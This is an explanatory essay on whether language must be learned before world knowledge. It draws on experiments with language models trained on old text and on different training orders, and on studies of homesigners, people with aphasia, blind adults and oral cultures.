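In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case: copper conducts, this wire is copper, so it conducts. Induction gets the rule from many wires. Abduction invents a rule that would explain something puzzling. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of the leap to the assumptions themselves. There was too little data for induction, and nobody can deduce a starting assumption. He suggests that models of the physical world, trained on several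 kinds of data, could supply what language models lack.

The word "structurally" looks too strong. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős's. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, quoted in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), considers this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions rather than just searching by brute force. He adds that, unlike Einstein, it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. People had also chosen the problem for the system, whereas Einstein had to choose his own.

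### Models that have read only old books

To run the 1911 test, researchers have to train a new model on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a current model to forget the last century doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of that period.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model on text from before 1900. As 张 reports, Hla then described to the model some of the evidence that led to modern physics, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 explanation. But it couldn't build on the idea, and most of its answers imitated the style of old physics without the reasoning. The test also included a large hint, because Hla gave the model the elevator thought experiment that helped Einstein develop general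 relativity.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, talkie, which they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They gave it a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it correctly wrote the decoding function by copying the original and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Its other correct programs were all single lines or slight changes to the examples. Larger versions did better, but performance improved slowly with size.

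Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and the same amount of computing. The twin knew more, as expected, but about half of its advantage disappeared when the researchers left out questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models were similar at understanding language and handling numbers. The old text was also in poor condition. In a separate experiment, training on pages transcribed by a conventional scanning program was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same pages, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent.

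Later knowledge can leak into these models through a modern introduction to an old book or a wrong date in a catalog. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes testing a model on 2,344 historical events to see whether it can recall any from after its cutoff. A single later textbook in the training data might spoil the 1911 test, so a success would be very hard to trust until someone had searched all the data for one.

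The failures so far are weak evidence about what AI can learn from text. Talkie learned from less than a hundredth of the 30 trillion tokens that LeCun gives for a modern language model, and nobody expects a modern model of that size to discover new physics either. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That is a small fraction of what today's models are trained on, and a 1911 cutoff would leave less. There may not be enough old writing to run Hassabis's test fairly unless developers find a way for models to learn more from each page.

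## Whether language has to be learned first

A model trained on a 1911 library would learn English and physics from the same pages, usually presented in random order. The claim that language has to be learned first implies that the model would still have to learn English before physics.

V-JEPA 2 learned enough about cups to move them without having studied a language, which is evidence against the literal claim that language has to be learned first. It is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that a system can learn a little about objects by itself but needs language before it can gain broad knowledge. AI researchers have proposed plans for educating machines since 1950, and they have disagreed about what machines should learn first.

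### Plans with stages

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested programming a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and guessed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. The teacher would reward and punish the machine, but Turing saw that this would be far too slow by itself, because each reward or punishment conveys at most one bit of information. So he also wanted the teacher to be able to give it orders in some symbolic language.

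Turing thought people should try two ways to start teaching a machine. One was to begin with an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give the machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them, so that it would learn about the things and the words together. He taught a simple child machine a few things, but considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

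Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, reversed the order by giving a machine everyday knowledge first so that it could later learn by reading. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explains why with the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Here "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both cases, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell which is meant. Lenat had already argued in *When Will Machines Learn?* that the lack of such knowledge was the main obstacle to programs that gather knowledge for themselves. His plan was for people to enter about a million facts by hand, in a logical notation, after which Cyc would start to learn by reading in the mid-1990s. Many were facts that nobody bothers to print, such as that half a lump of peanut butter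 is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

By 1995 Cyc had taken a hundred person-years of work and contained a million facts. Lenat thought reading could soon replace typing as its main source of knowledge. That never happened, although Cyc eventually grew to about 30 million statements, at a cost of some $200 million. This is poor evidence that knowledge can't come before reading, because it may show only that typing is a bad way to supply the knowledge.

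NELL, the web-reading program that Russell used to illustrate the circle between reading and knowledge, started with much less. In 2010 its developers gave it a few hundred categories and relations, with about a dozen examples of each, and had it read the web continuously. From the names of some cities, it could learn that "mayor of" often comes before a city, then use that phrase to find more cities. Its knowledge and its command of English were supposed to grow together, and they did, but its mistakes grew too. In the end it gave high confidence to only a small fraction of what it had gathered.

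*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) gives the clearest plan for starting with language. It proposes raising a learner in a simulated "kindergarten" made entirely of text, where a scripted teacher sets tasks and gives rewards of 1 or −1, and a scripted environment responds to commands. The learner would first repeat single characters, then words, then commands such as "I move", and would notice that these commands changed its position. It would go on to tasks with several steps, such as finding an apple by moving and looking until one appeared, and would learn to ask the teacher for directions. Only then would it learn to read ordinary text and use the Internet, where it could find most of what people know.

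Mikolov and colleagues chose language mainly because it is the easiest way for people to tell a machine what they want. They didn't require the machine to think in language, and were prepared to add images if teaching it through text proved too narrow. So even their plan only weakly supports the claim that language has to be learned first.

Two years later, *CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) presented a platform for testing such learners. In one of its simplest tasks, the learner receives the description "AB or CD", one bit at a time, and has to say whether ABAB matches it. Baroni and colleagues guessed that no existing method could solve these tasks without an astronomical number of examples. The paper describes elementary tasks but reports no system that had learned to solve them.

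DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded both starting points through its Machine Common Sense program, announced in 2018. It paid some teams to build systems that learned from experience about objects, places and other agents, aiming for the abilities of an 18-month-old child. It paid others to build a system that learned common sense by reading the web. Because the two tracks were separate, the program compared the starting points but didn't test the order in which one system should learn both.

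### One penalty for grammar and facts

Modern language models came from a much simpler plan with hardly any stages. Mikolov and colleagues had mentioned in passing that once their learner could read, it could also learn from patterns in large amounts of text. Developers of language models started with that step and found that a network could learn from text without first being able to read.

This works because the same penalty, −log *p* for the word that actually comes next, applies to everything the network doesn't know. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", a network that has learned only which words often appear side by side may give "is" a probability of 30 percent after "cabinet" and "are" 10 percent, because "cabinet" is singular. Its penalty for "are" is then about 2.3. A network can learn to match the verb with "keys" without being taught what a plural is. It might then give "are"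 38 percent and "is" 2 percent, which reduces the penalty to about 1.0.

In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", grammar does little to predict the last word, since "Sydney" would fit just as well. A network that has learned only that a city is likely might give "Canberra" one chance in a thousand, for a penalty of 6.9. If it has learned the fact and gives "Canberra" 80 percent, the penalty falls to 0.2. The training program adjusts the weights in the same way whether a sentence teaches grammar or geography, and doesn't need to distinguish between them.

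The network will probably learn to match verbs to their subjects first, though, because it gets far more practice at that. Suppose that in a million sentences, 20,000 depend on this kind of agreement and two mention Australia's capital. Learning agreement would then reduce the total penalty by about 27,000, and learning the fact by about 13. On these made-up figures, training pushes the network about two thousand times as hard toward the grammar as toward the fact, even though the fact doesn't depend on the grammar.

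Learning both at once also makes early mistakes less dangerous than they were for NELL, which stored a belief and used it to find others. A language model's weights change slightly after each batch of text, and later text that contradicts a mistake pushes them back. In Lenat's example, the article about the arrests may go on to describe nervous officers. A network that took "they" to mean the police would predict this better, so the same words can improve both its handling of pronouns and its knowledge of police, even if it starts with a poor grasp of each.

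### What language models learn first

Researchers can follow this process by saving copies of a model during training and testing each one. Liu, Wang and colleagues did this in an early study, *Probing Across Time* (2021). They retrained RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in missing words, and saved about 62 copies. On tests of sentence structure, the model made 97 percent of its total improvement in the first fifth of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, it took more than half of training to reach 97 percent of its best score, and it never learned many of the reasoning tasks. Later models reason far better, but the order of learning has held up fairly well.

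AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, found a similar order in Pythia, a family of models that predict the next word. They tested eight model sizes at 34 points in training. The grammar tests included pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them correct. Scores on the grammar tests leveled off after about 4 billion tokens, little more than 1 percent of the 300 billion used in training. Scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, which included questions on school science and everyday physics, rose later and kept rising.

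Part of that gap may come from the tests. Even untrained networks scored above chance on the grammar tests, and a model can't improve much on an easy test once it gets nearly everything right. But brain scans hint that the two abilities do develop on different schedules. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that during training, OLMo-2 7B, another open model, became better at predicting activity in the left half of people's brains than in the right. This difference followed the model's progress in grammar more closely than its progress in using language to deal with the world.

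In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 91 small tasks to models from four families. They counted a task as learned when a model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold. The models learned the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean identical orders. They learned copying first, then many simple operations on words and how to find a fact in a short passage, then logic and simple knowledge of the world, and later still arithmetic with several steps. So the models could usually read a number from a passage before they could recall many facts from training.

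### Easier, or necessary?

None of these timetables shows that the early skills are necessary for the later ones. Most children can ride a tricycle before they can do long division, but a child who never rode one can still learn to divide.

Liu, Sun and colleagues designed some of their tasks to examine this more closely. One asks for the "-ing" form of a word, another asks for a word in capitals, and a third combines them, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING". In 76 comparisons, models learned the combination no earlier than its parts in 54, before one of them in 19, and before both in 3. Some of these reversals may come from imprecise measurement, because the researchers tested the models only about once every 20 billion tokens. They also say that although the tasks depend on each other by design, a model doesn't have to learn them that way. If models don't reliably learn the parts first even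 for a task as simple as turning "run" into "RUNNING", it would be rash to conclude that they need grammar to learn geography just because they usually learn grammar first.

A better test is to give a network the early skill and see whether it learns the later one faster. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues did something close to this in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), using short biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, which the network could not infer from anything else in the text.

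The network soon learned which answers were common overall. If there were 200 equally common birthplaces, for instance, it would give each a probability of 1 in 200, for a penalty of about 5.3, the lowest possible without knowing about particular people. It then stopped improving for a time nearly proportional to the number of people before it started to learn who was born where.

During the delay, the network was learning which earlier words to use for each prediction. Transformers do this through a mechanism called attention. To recall a birthplace, the network has to draw on the person's name, but at first it paid more attention to the surrounding words that showed what kind of fact was coming. Zucchet and colleagues trained new networks from scratch but replaced their attention patterns with ones from the original network at different points in its training. The delay disappeared when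 the patterns came from after the original network's delay. Patterns from very early in training made the new networks learn more slowly than patterns from an untrained network did, which showed that what the original network learned first was getting in the way.

One early skill made facts much easier to learn, but Zucchet and colleagues think a network can learn facts without it, though slowly and probably with worse results on new sentences. The skill connects a name with the facts stored about it, which is not much like knowing a language. A system that learned from video would presumably need a similar skill to connect a face with the facts stored about the person.

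The researchers also found that a network trained on sentences about a small group of people before the full group learned more facts in the end, especially when the full group was large. Both stages used the same kind of sentences, so the benefit came from starting with a few facts, not from starting with language.

### Changing the order

If a model has to learn simple language before complicated knowledge, developers should be able to speed up training by ordering the text from simple to complicated, such as nursery rhymes before encyclopedias. Researchers call this ordering a curriculum. Many have tried it in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter while growing up.

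The results give sorting little support. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first edition, from 2023, reports a significant improvement from a curriculum in only one case. Changes to the networks' design, training objective and text preparation helped more consistently. The best approach in the 2024 edition also changed the objective, combining next-word prediction with filling in blanks. Someone could still find a good curriculum, but if easy language were a prerequisite, networks probably wouldn't do so well with everything mixed together.

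A more radical change is to train a network on something other than human language first. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) describes training a network about the size of GPT-2 on artificial symbol sequences, each with one kind of structure, before giving it English, Japanese or Basque. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) describes artificial languages that include strings of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually be closed, much as "if" leads a reader to expect a "then" many words later. A network with a billion weights that started with such a language predicted English as accurately as one trained only on English, with 33 percent fewer tokens in total.

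Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, moved further from language by first training a model on series of grids. Each grid has 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a small random network computes each cell's next state from the current states of the cell and its eight neighbors. Each series follows a different rule, so the model must infer the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one well. After 164 million tokens of grids, the researchers trained the model on ordinary text, mathematics or code.

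The grids seemed to help. They lowered the model's perplexity on text by up to 6 percent. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty, so a 6 percent drop means the average penalty fell by about 0.06.) The largest models reached a given level up to 1.6 times faster. More surprisingly, Lee and colleagues found that starting with the grids worked better than starting with ten times as many tokens of ordinary text. But the effect on reasoning was small. On a set of school mathematics problems, with 32 tries at each, the model's score rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

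Much of this advantage has since disappeared. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues repeated the grid experiment in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) and at first got a similar improvement of 5.4 percent. Then they changed the range of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. Both models improved, but the one trained only on text improved more and caught up. They also noticed that when earlier studies started models on ordinary text, they reset part of the training program before moving on to the main text. This reset made results worse in their tests, so the comparison with text may have been unfair.

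Stern and colleagues next tested whether the extra stage was a better use of computation than more training on text. They gave every model the same total amount of computation, but for some models they used up to a tenth of it on brackets, grids or other material before the main text. None of these models predicted text better than those trained only on text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, repeating the text worked better than training on brackets. The extra stage did help when it was added on top of the normal training and only 50 or 100 million tokens of text were available, but this benefit was gone by a billion tokens.

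These results weaken the hope of training on less text, but they still show that language doesn't have to be the first thing a network learns. A network can spend its first stage of training on material that contains no human language and then learn English about as well as one that started with English, though the first stage uses up computing time. Language could still have to come before knowledge of the world, because brackets and random grids might prepare a network to notice patterns but can't teach it facts about the world, such as that cups break.

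Researchers could test whether language has to be learned first by training three copies of one network on the same video and text. One copy would get the text first, one the video first, and one a mixture throughout. If broad knowledge has to be built on language, the copy that started with video should still perform worse at the end of training, even on questions about things the video shows clearly. If it did as well as the others, there would be very little reason to think that language has to come first.

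Forgetting could distort the comparison. Stern and colleagues found that models lost what they had learned from brackets and grids once they moved on to text, unless the two were mixed throughout training. Similarly, when Zucchet and colleagues taught a trained network about new people, it quickly lost many of the facts it already had, and continuing to train it on the old biographies only partly prevented this. The copy that started with video might therefore do badly because it had forgotten the video, not because it had learned the language too late. To tell these apart, the researchers would need to test each copy at the end of its first stage as well, and keep some of the earlier material in the second stage.

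## Evidence from people who lack language, sight or literacy

Every child goes through something like the video-first stage of that experiment, since babies watch and handle things for about a year before they say a word. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants*, showed babies a screen that swung backward toward a box. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped, which suggests they expected solid things to block each other.

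Animals are clearer evidence of understanding without language than babies are, because babies hear a lot of speech in their first five months. New Caledonian crows will drop things into a tube of water to raise floating food within reach, and they mostly choose objects that sink. Some sense of number also exists without words. *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers* (2009) reports that newborns matched pictures of 4 to 18 objects with sequences of the same number of sounds. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* lists monkeys, fish and horses among the animals that can keep track of one to three objects.

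All this is still far from general knowledge of the world. To find out what language adds, researchers have studied people who grew up without it or lost it.

### Counting without number words

Gagne and Coppola (2017) write in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* that 90 to 95 percent of deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language. If there is also no school for deaf children within reach, a child may never learn a language that anyone else uses. People who grow up this way invent gestures to communicate with their families. Researchers call the gestures homesign and the people homesigners. Homesign has some grammar, so homesigners do have some language, but without a shared language they miss most of what other people could have told them.

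Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four homesigners in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29, who had jobs and used money. In one set of tasks, the experimenter laid out poker chips or knocked on the person's fist, and the person had to produce the same number of chips or knocks. The homesigners were right 93 percent of the time for one to three items but only 33 percent of the time for larger sets. On the larger sets, four hearing Nicaraguans who also hadn't been to school scored 91 percent, and two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94 percent. So neither deafness nor lack of schooling seems to explain the homesigners' low scores on larger sets.

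The homesigners' wrong answers were usually close. One of them, retelling a story about ten sheep, held up nine fingers. In another task, homesigners and hearing adults had to report how many items were on a card. When they saw the card for only a second or two, the homesigners were exactly right for 31 percent of the larger sets and the hearing adults for 34 percent. With unlimited time, the hearing adults could count and did well, but the homesigners reached only 44 percent.

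Estimating is a poor substitute for counting. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people could judge which of two groups had more dots. The results imply that Brazilian adults' estimates of the number of dots are typically off by about 19 percent, or about two in either direction for ten objects. If the errors follow a bell curve, someone who only estimates will be exactly right about one time in five with ten objects, and about one time in ten with twenty.

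The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact number. Spaepen and colleagues put some objects in a box, held up that many fingers, and then stirred the objects, removed one or doubled them. The homesigners repeated the original gesture 97 percent of the time when the number hadn't changed, and never when it had. When the number changed, they nearly always changed the gesture in the right direction, but they lacked a reliable way to work out the new number.

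In a list of number words, each word stands for one more than the word before it, and the last word a person says when counting stands for the whole set. Nine raised fingers are more like nine separate marks than a single symbol for nine. Spaepen and colleagues add that tally marks, written numerals or an abacus might serve the same purpose as number words. If so, the homesigners lacked a tool that people usually get through language but could get in another way.

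Evidence from hearing people points in the same direction. The Awetý of Brazil have twenty number words. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues asked 12 Awetý speakers to match sets of up to 20 blocks or knocks. The speakers were right between 87.5 and 97 percent of the time on average, not reliably different from 12 Portuguese speakers. Nobody tested them above 20, so the result doesn't show that their number words set a limit. An earlier study of the Tsimane' in Bolivia did look for a limit, and found that people who could count to about 20 seemed to switch from exact answers to estimates above the highest number they could count to, at least in harder tasks. However, a study of Indigenous Australian children suggests that exact number can develop through more general mental abilities. Schooling and trade also vary between these groups, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of number words.

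### Knowing what someone else wrongly believes

Understanding other people's beliefs is a more important test, because much of the best case for strict necessity concerns this kind of knowledge. Psychologists often test it with false beliefs. A child sees Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room, and someone then moves the marble to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket has understood that Sally's belief is now false.

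Gagne and Coppola designed a version of the test that didn't depend on following a story. They offered each person plates with one, two and four cookies, and everyone chose the four, which turned out to be ceramic fakes. Then a second person who hadn't seen the trick came in, and the participant could earn a little money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. In another version, a matchbox held a key instead of matches, and participants had to predict whether the newcomer would pair the box with a candle or a padlock.

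The researchers also gave them a test about an outdated photograph. They took an instant picture of a toy duck on a chair, laid the picture face down, and replaced the duck with a truck. To say what the picture would show, a person has to keep in mind a situation that no longer exists, but doesn't have to think about anyone's beliefs.

| Group | Photograph | Cookies | Matchbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
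| Homesigners | All passed | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First users of Nicaraguan Sign Language | All passed | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing adults with little or no schooling | All passed | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners had watched other people for about 30 years and could tell what someone across a table saw, yet none of them predicted the newcomer's mistake. But there were only four of them, and if each had the same even chance of passing the cookie test as the hearing adults, all four would fail one time in 16. Half the hearing adults also failed, although they had spoken Spanish all their lives, so language isn't enough to pass.

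A larger study, *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018), found a similar gap. Of 35 deaf young people in Peru, 34 passed the photograph test, but only 7 passed one test of false belief and only 11 passed another.

Deaf children began to create Nicaraguan Sign Language in the late 1970s, after a special education center in Managua brought them together. Later groups of children learned a richer version from the earlier ones. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared eight signers from the first group, by then adults, with ten younger signers from the second. The older signers had more life experience but rarely used signs for mental states such as thinking or knowing, and they generally failed a false-belief test that required little language. As some of them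 developed more language over the next two years, their understanding of false beliefs improved.

This is better evidence than a single comparison between groups, because the same people changed. It also suggests that the ability can develop late. Morgan and Kegl had found in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind* that signers who learned the language by age ten did better on such tests, but an early start evidently isn't necessary.

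Language may help us understand other people's thoughts because, as Lupyan and colleagues point out, we mainly learn what others are thinking when they tell us. Sentence structure may matter too. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" can be true when the marble is in the box, so a true sentence can contain a false statement. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes studies of deaf children with delayed language in which understanding such sentences predicted success on false-belief tests, even those that used few words.

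Abilities that develop later are less clearly tied to when someone learned a language. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* reviews a study of deaf young adults in which the age at which they learned to sign didn't predict how well they did on harder tests, such as those on sarcasm and double bluffs. However, the researchers probably gave those tests in writing, so the results may partly reflect how well the participants read.

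### Losing language as an adult

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. Unlike homesigners, people with aphasia have usually used language for decades and learned through it. *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) studied three men who had lost most of their grammar. None of them could build a new sentence, and when given "The man killed the lion", they couldn't reliably pick the right picture over one in which the lion killed the man.

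Yet they could calculate. One man got 19 of 20 problems right in each of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. All three distinguished 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, where order matters just as it does in the sentence about the lion. They also understood brackets. In 36 ÷ (3 × 2), someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. On 64 problems where the brackets mattered, the men got between 43 and 52 right, and only one to four of each man's errors came from working in the wrong order.

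Two of the men had trouble with number words as well as grammar, so they probably weren't calculating in words. All three worked well with written numerals. But they still understood many single words, and one had been a university professor with advanced knowledge of mathematics. These cases show that a person can calculate without working grammar, but they don't show that a person can calculate without any language.

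Other studies have found that reasoning suffers along with language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) examined the records of 81 people who had had strokes in the left half of the brain. In one test, people sort cards by color, shape or number. They are told whether each choice is correct and have to work out the rule, which changes without warning. The 46 people with aphasia completed 2.6 of 6 rounds on average, compared with 4.4 for the 35 without it. Those who had more trouble understanding speech also tended to do worse on the test.

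In a second comparison, with 60 people, those with aphasia scored significantly worse at arranging pictures into a story but not at spotting what was missing from a drawing. Baldo and colleagues interpret this as a problem with reasoning, not general mental ability. The contrast between the tasks is weaker than this suggests, because the gap was 26 percentage points on the first and 19.5 on the second, and a slightly larger share of the people with aphasia were clinically impaired on the second. Their areas of brain damage were also about four times as large, on average, as those of the other participants. The researchers adjusted for size, but this can't fully account for which nearby areas a stroke has damaged.

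One person who reasons well with almost no language is better evidence about whether reasoning requires language than a group average, which could be low for some other reason. *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria* describes a 34-year-old man who had lost nearly all speech after a massive hemorrhage at 19. He scored 43 out of 60 on Raven's matrices, a test of choosing the shape that completes a pattern, and his doctors judged his nonverbal reasoning intact. But *Inner Speech*, a review, describes a study of 107 stroke patients in which those with aphasia did worse on Raven's, particularly on puzzles about how several shapes are related.

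A patient who can't speak may still be able to talk silently to himself. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which 82 percent of participants with aphasia said they could hear in their heads the word they wanted but couldn't say it. They suspect that losing this inner speech is what damages reasoning. Experiments with healthy people give this idea some support. In several studies, repeating nonsense syllables disrupted problem-solving much more than tapping a rhythm did, but other studies found no such effect.

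Baldo and colleagues also describe a woman they call Chelsea, whose deafness went untreated until she got hearing aids at 32. She then learned many words but very little grammar. On a simple version of Raven's, she solved all the puzzles that needed only a matching pattern but just 20 percent of those about relations. She was average or better at copying designs with blocks and at jigsaw puzzles, but did badly at arranging pictures into a story. She may have found the picture stories hard because she had missed school. Gagne and Coppola avoided picture sequences in their own tests because people who haven't been to school have little experience of reading pictures in order. Her trouble with Raven's is harder to explain that way, though her lack of schooling could still have contributed.

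### What language is for

Cognitive scientists disagree about how to interpret such cases. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (*Nature*, 2024) that people use language mainly to share thoughts, which they form in some other way. Their evidence comes partly from people with severe aphasia who can still reason, and partly from brain scans. Certain areas in the frontal and temporal lobes become active when someone hears or reads sentences, but not when the same person does arithmetic, understands an action, or works out what another person believes. Fedorenko and her colleagues also argue that languages have the features expected of an efficient code for communication. For example, common words tend to be short.

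Lupyan and colleagues accept that these brain areas are specialized but deny that this shows thought is independent of language. They argue that adults have practiced language for so long that the brain may have come to handle its sounds and grammar separately from other tasks. They compare this to language models, in which researchers have found specialized circuits for matching verbs to subjects. A model probably uses quite different mechanisms to diagnose a patient, but that does not mean it could have learned to diagnose without language.

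They also cite experiments in which language changes what people do. Hearing a word can make people notice a picture they would otherwise have missed. People with aphasia can find it hard to see that cherries and bricks share the color red. Seeing this requires picking out color and ignoring everything else, which a word like "red" may help people do.

Some of the disagreement comes from asking about different times, since language could be necessary to learn an ability but not to use it afterward. A brain scan shows what a person uses during a task, not how they learned to do it. For example, someone who learned a route from written directions can later drive it without them, and a scan during the drive would show no sign of reading.

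The evidence on false beliefs fits this idea well. Homesigners, who never had a shared language, fail false-belief tests, whereas Lupyan and colleagues note that people who lose language as adults have no pronounced difficulty with such reasoning. Similarly, in arithmetic, homesigners struggle to match sets of more than three objects, but Varley's three patients could divide and use brackets. Varley and colleagues suggest that number words may help children acquire number concepts that adults can later use without them. But they doubt that arithmetic develops from grammar, because some children with language disorders still learn to calculate.

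Lupyan and colleagues say their opponents believe language is "strictly communicative", which is a stronger claim than the "primarily" in the *Nature* title. Fedorenko and colleagues also call language a powerful way to pass on cultural knowledge, so both sides can agree that people learn most of what they know about the wider world through language. If Fedorenko and colleagues are right, a machine may not need language to think, but it would still need some way to learn what people have told one another.

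### What blind people know about color

People born blind have no visual experience, but they have language, hearing and touch, and they can know a good deal about how things look. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to rank animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and color. Blind and sighted people largely agreed about size, shape and texture, but much less about color.

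Blind people did not do best on color, as we would expect if they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering what others told them. It is easy to say that an elephant is gray and hard to describe its shape, and the researchers confirmed that sighted people found color the easiest of these features to put into words. Blind people's answers suggested that they had worked out much of what they knew. Someone who knows that bats are mammals and that they fly can guess that they have fur like a mouse and a shape something like a bird's. Such reasoning doesn't help with color, since you can't infer much about whether an animal is brown or gray from the fact that it is a mammal.

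Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019) that language contains more information about appearance than people state outright. The names of animals that look alike tend to appear in similar contexts, so a listener could pick up some of this information without hearing the animals described. Kim and colleagues answered that getting from such patterns to an animal's shape is itself a kind of inference. Both sides think people can learn things from language that nobody has told them directly.

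Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis suggested that color was the exception because sighted people's language is a poor guide to typical animal colors. People often mention a color when it is unusual. For example, "black sheep" is a common English phrase, but speakers have little reason to mention that an ordinary sheep is white.

In a later study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But they understood equally well how color works. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same color, but not two cars. A stop sign's color is part of how it does its job. Both groups also made similar predictions about objects the researchers had invented, which participants couldn't have remembered from a conversation.

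So talk had conveyed the general principles of color better than it had conveyed particular facts. Language models seem to do better with the facts, probably because they have read far more descriptions than anyone could hear. Neither case shows how well a learner would do with words alone. A blind person can still stroke a dog, and already knows from touch what it means for two things to have the same shape.

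### Knowledge without writing

Societies without writing have kept large bodies of knowledge by word of mouth. In 1976 Mau Piailug, a navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal, guided a sailing canoe from Hawaii to Tahiti, roughly 4,000 kilometers, without instruments. He had trained since childhood to memorize where stars rise and set and to read the swells. He learned partly through words and chants, and partly with pebbles laid out to represent the stars.

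Oral knowledge can also be exact. Priests in India passed on the Rigveda, a collection of more than a thousand hymns, by recitation for many centuries. To guard against mistakes, students also learned to recite it in special patterns. In one pattern, they recite the words *a b c* as

*ab ba ab, bc cb bc*.

Every word except the first and last occurs six times, next to both of its neighbors and in both orders. If a student drops a word or swaps two, the pairs no longer match. The repetition is much like the extra digits that computers add to a message to detect errors. But learning to recite this way takes years of practice and a teacher's time, so it suits a body of hymns much better than a tax code that changes every year.

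Some scholars have argued that writing also changes how people reason. In Central Asia in the early 1930s, the psychologist Alexander Luria told villagers that all bears in the far north are white and that a certain place is in the far north, then asked what color the bears there were. Many who had never been to school declined to answer because they hadn't visited the place. Those with some schooling usually concluded that the bears were white. But they had learned to read while going to school, so either literacy or schooling could explain the difference.

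In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole describe a way to separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. The Vai people of Liberia have their own script, which most of its readers learned from friends or relatives and used for letters and records. Other Vai learned to read Arabic to study the Qur'an, or English at school. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who had learned to read without going to school with people who had done both or neither.

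Reading the Vai script brought no general improvement in logic or classification. Schooling had a clearer effect, especially on how well people explained their answers. Literacy did improve skills close to what people used it for. People who wrote letters in Vai, and so had to explain things to distant readers, were better at explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it. Those who had memorized the Qur'an were better at recalling a list that grew one word at a time. This counts against the idea that learning to read makes a mind more intelligent by itself. The Vai had few books in their script to learn from, so it doesn't show that reading adds little knowledge.

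### Learning to read and reading to learn

Children who do have books can't learn much from them at first. In *Stages of Reading Development* (1983), the education researcher Jeanne Chall distinguished "learning to read" from "reading to learn". Until about age eight, children mostly learn to recognize written words and read them fluently. By Chall's estimates, a child after about a year of this understands more than 4,000 spoken words but can read only about 600. From about nine, children begin to use books to learn new things. Reading doesn't become a more efficient way to learn than listening until adolescence.

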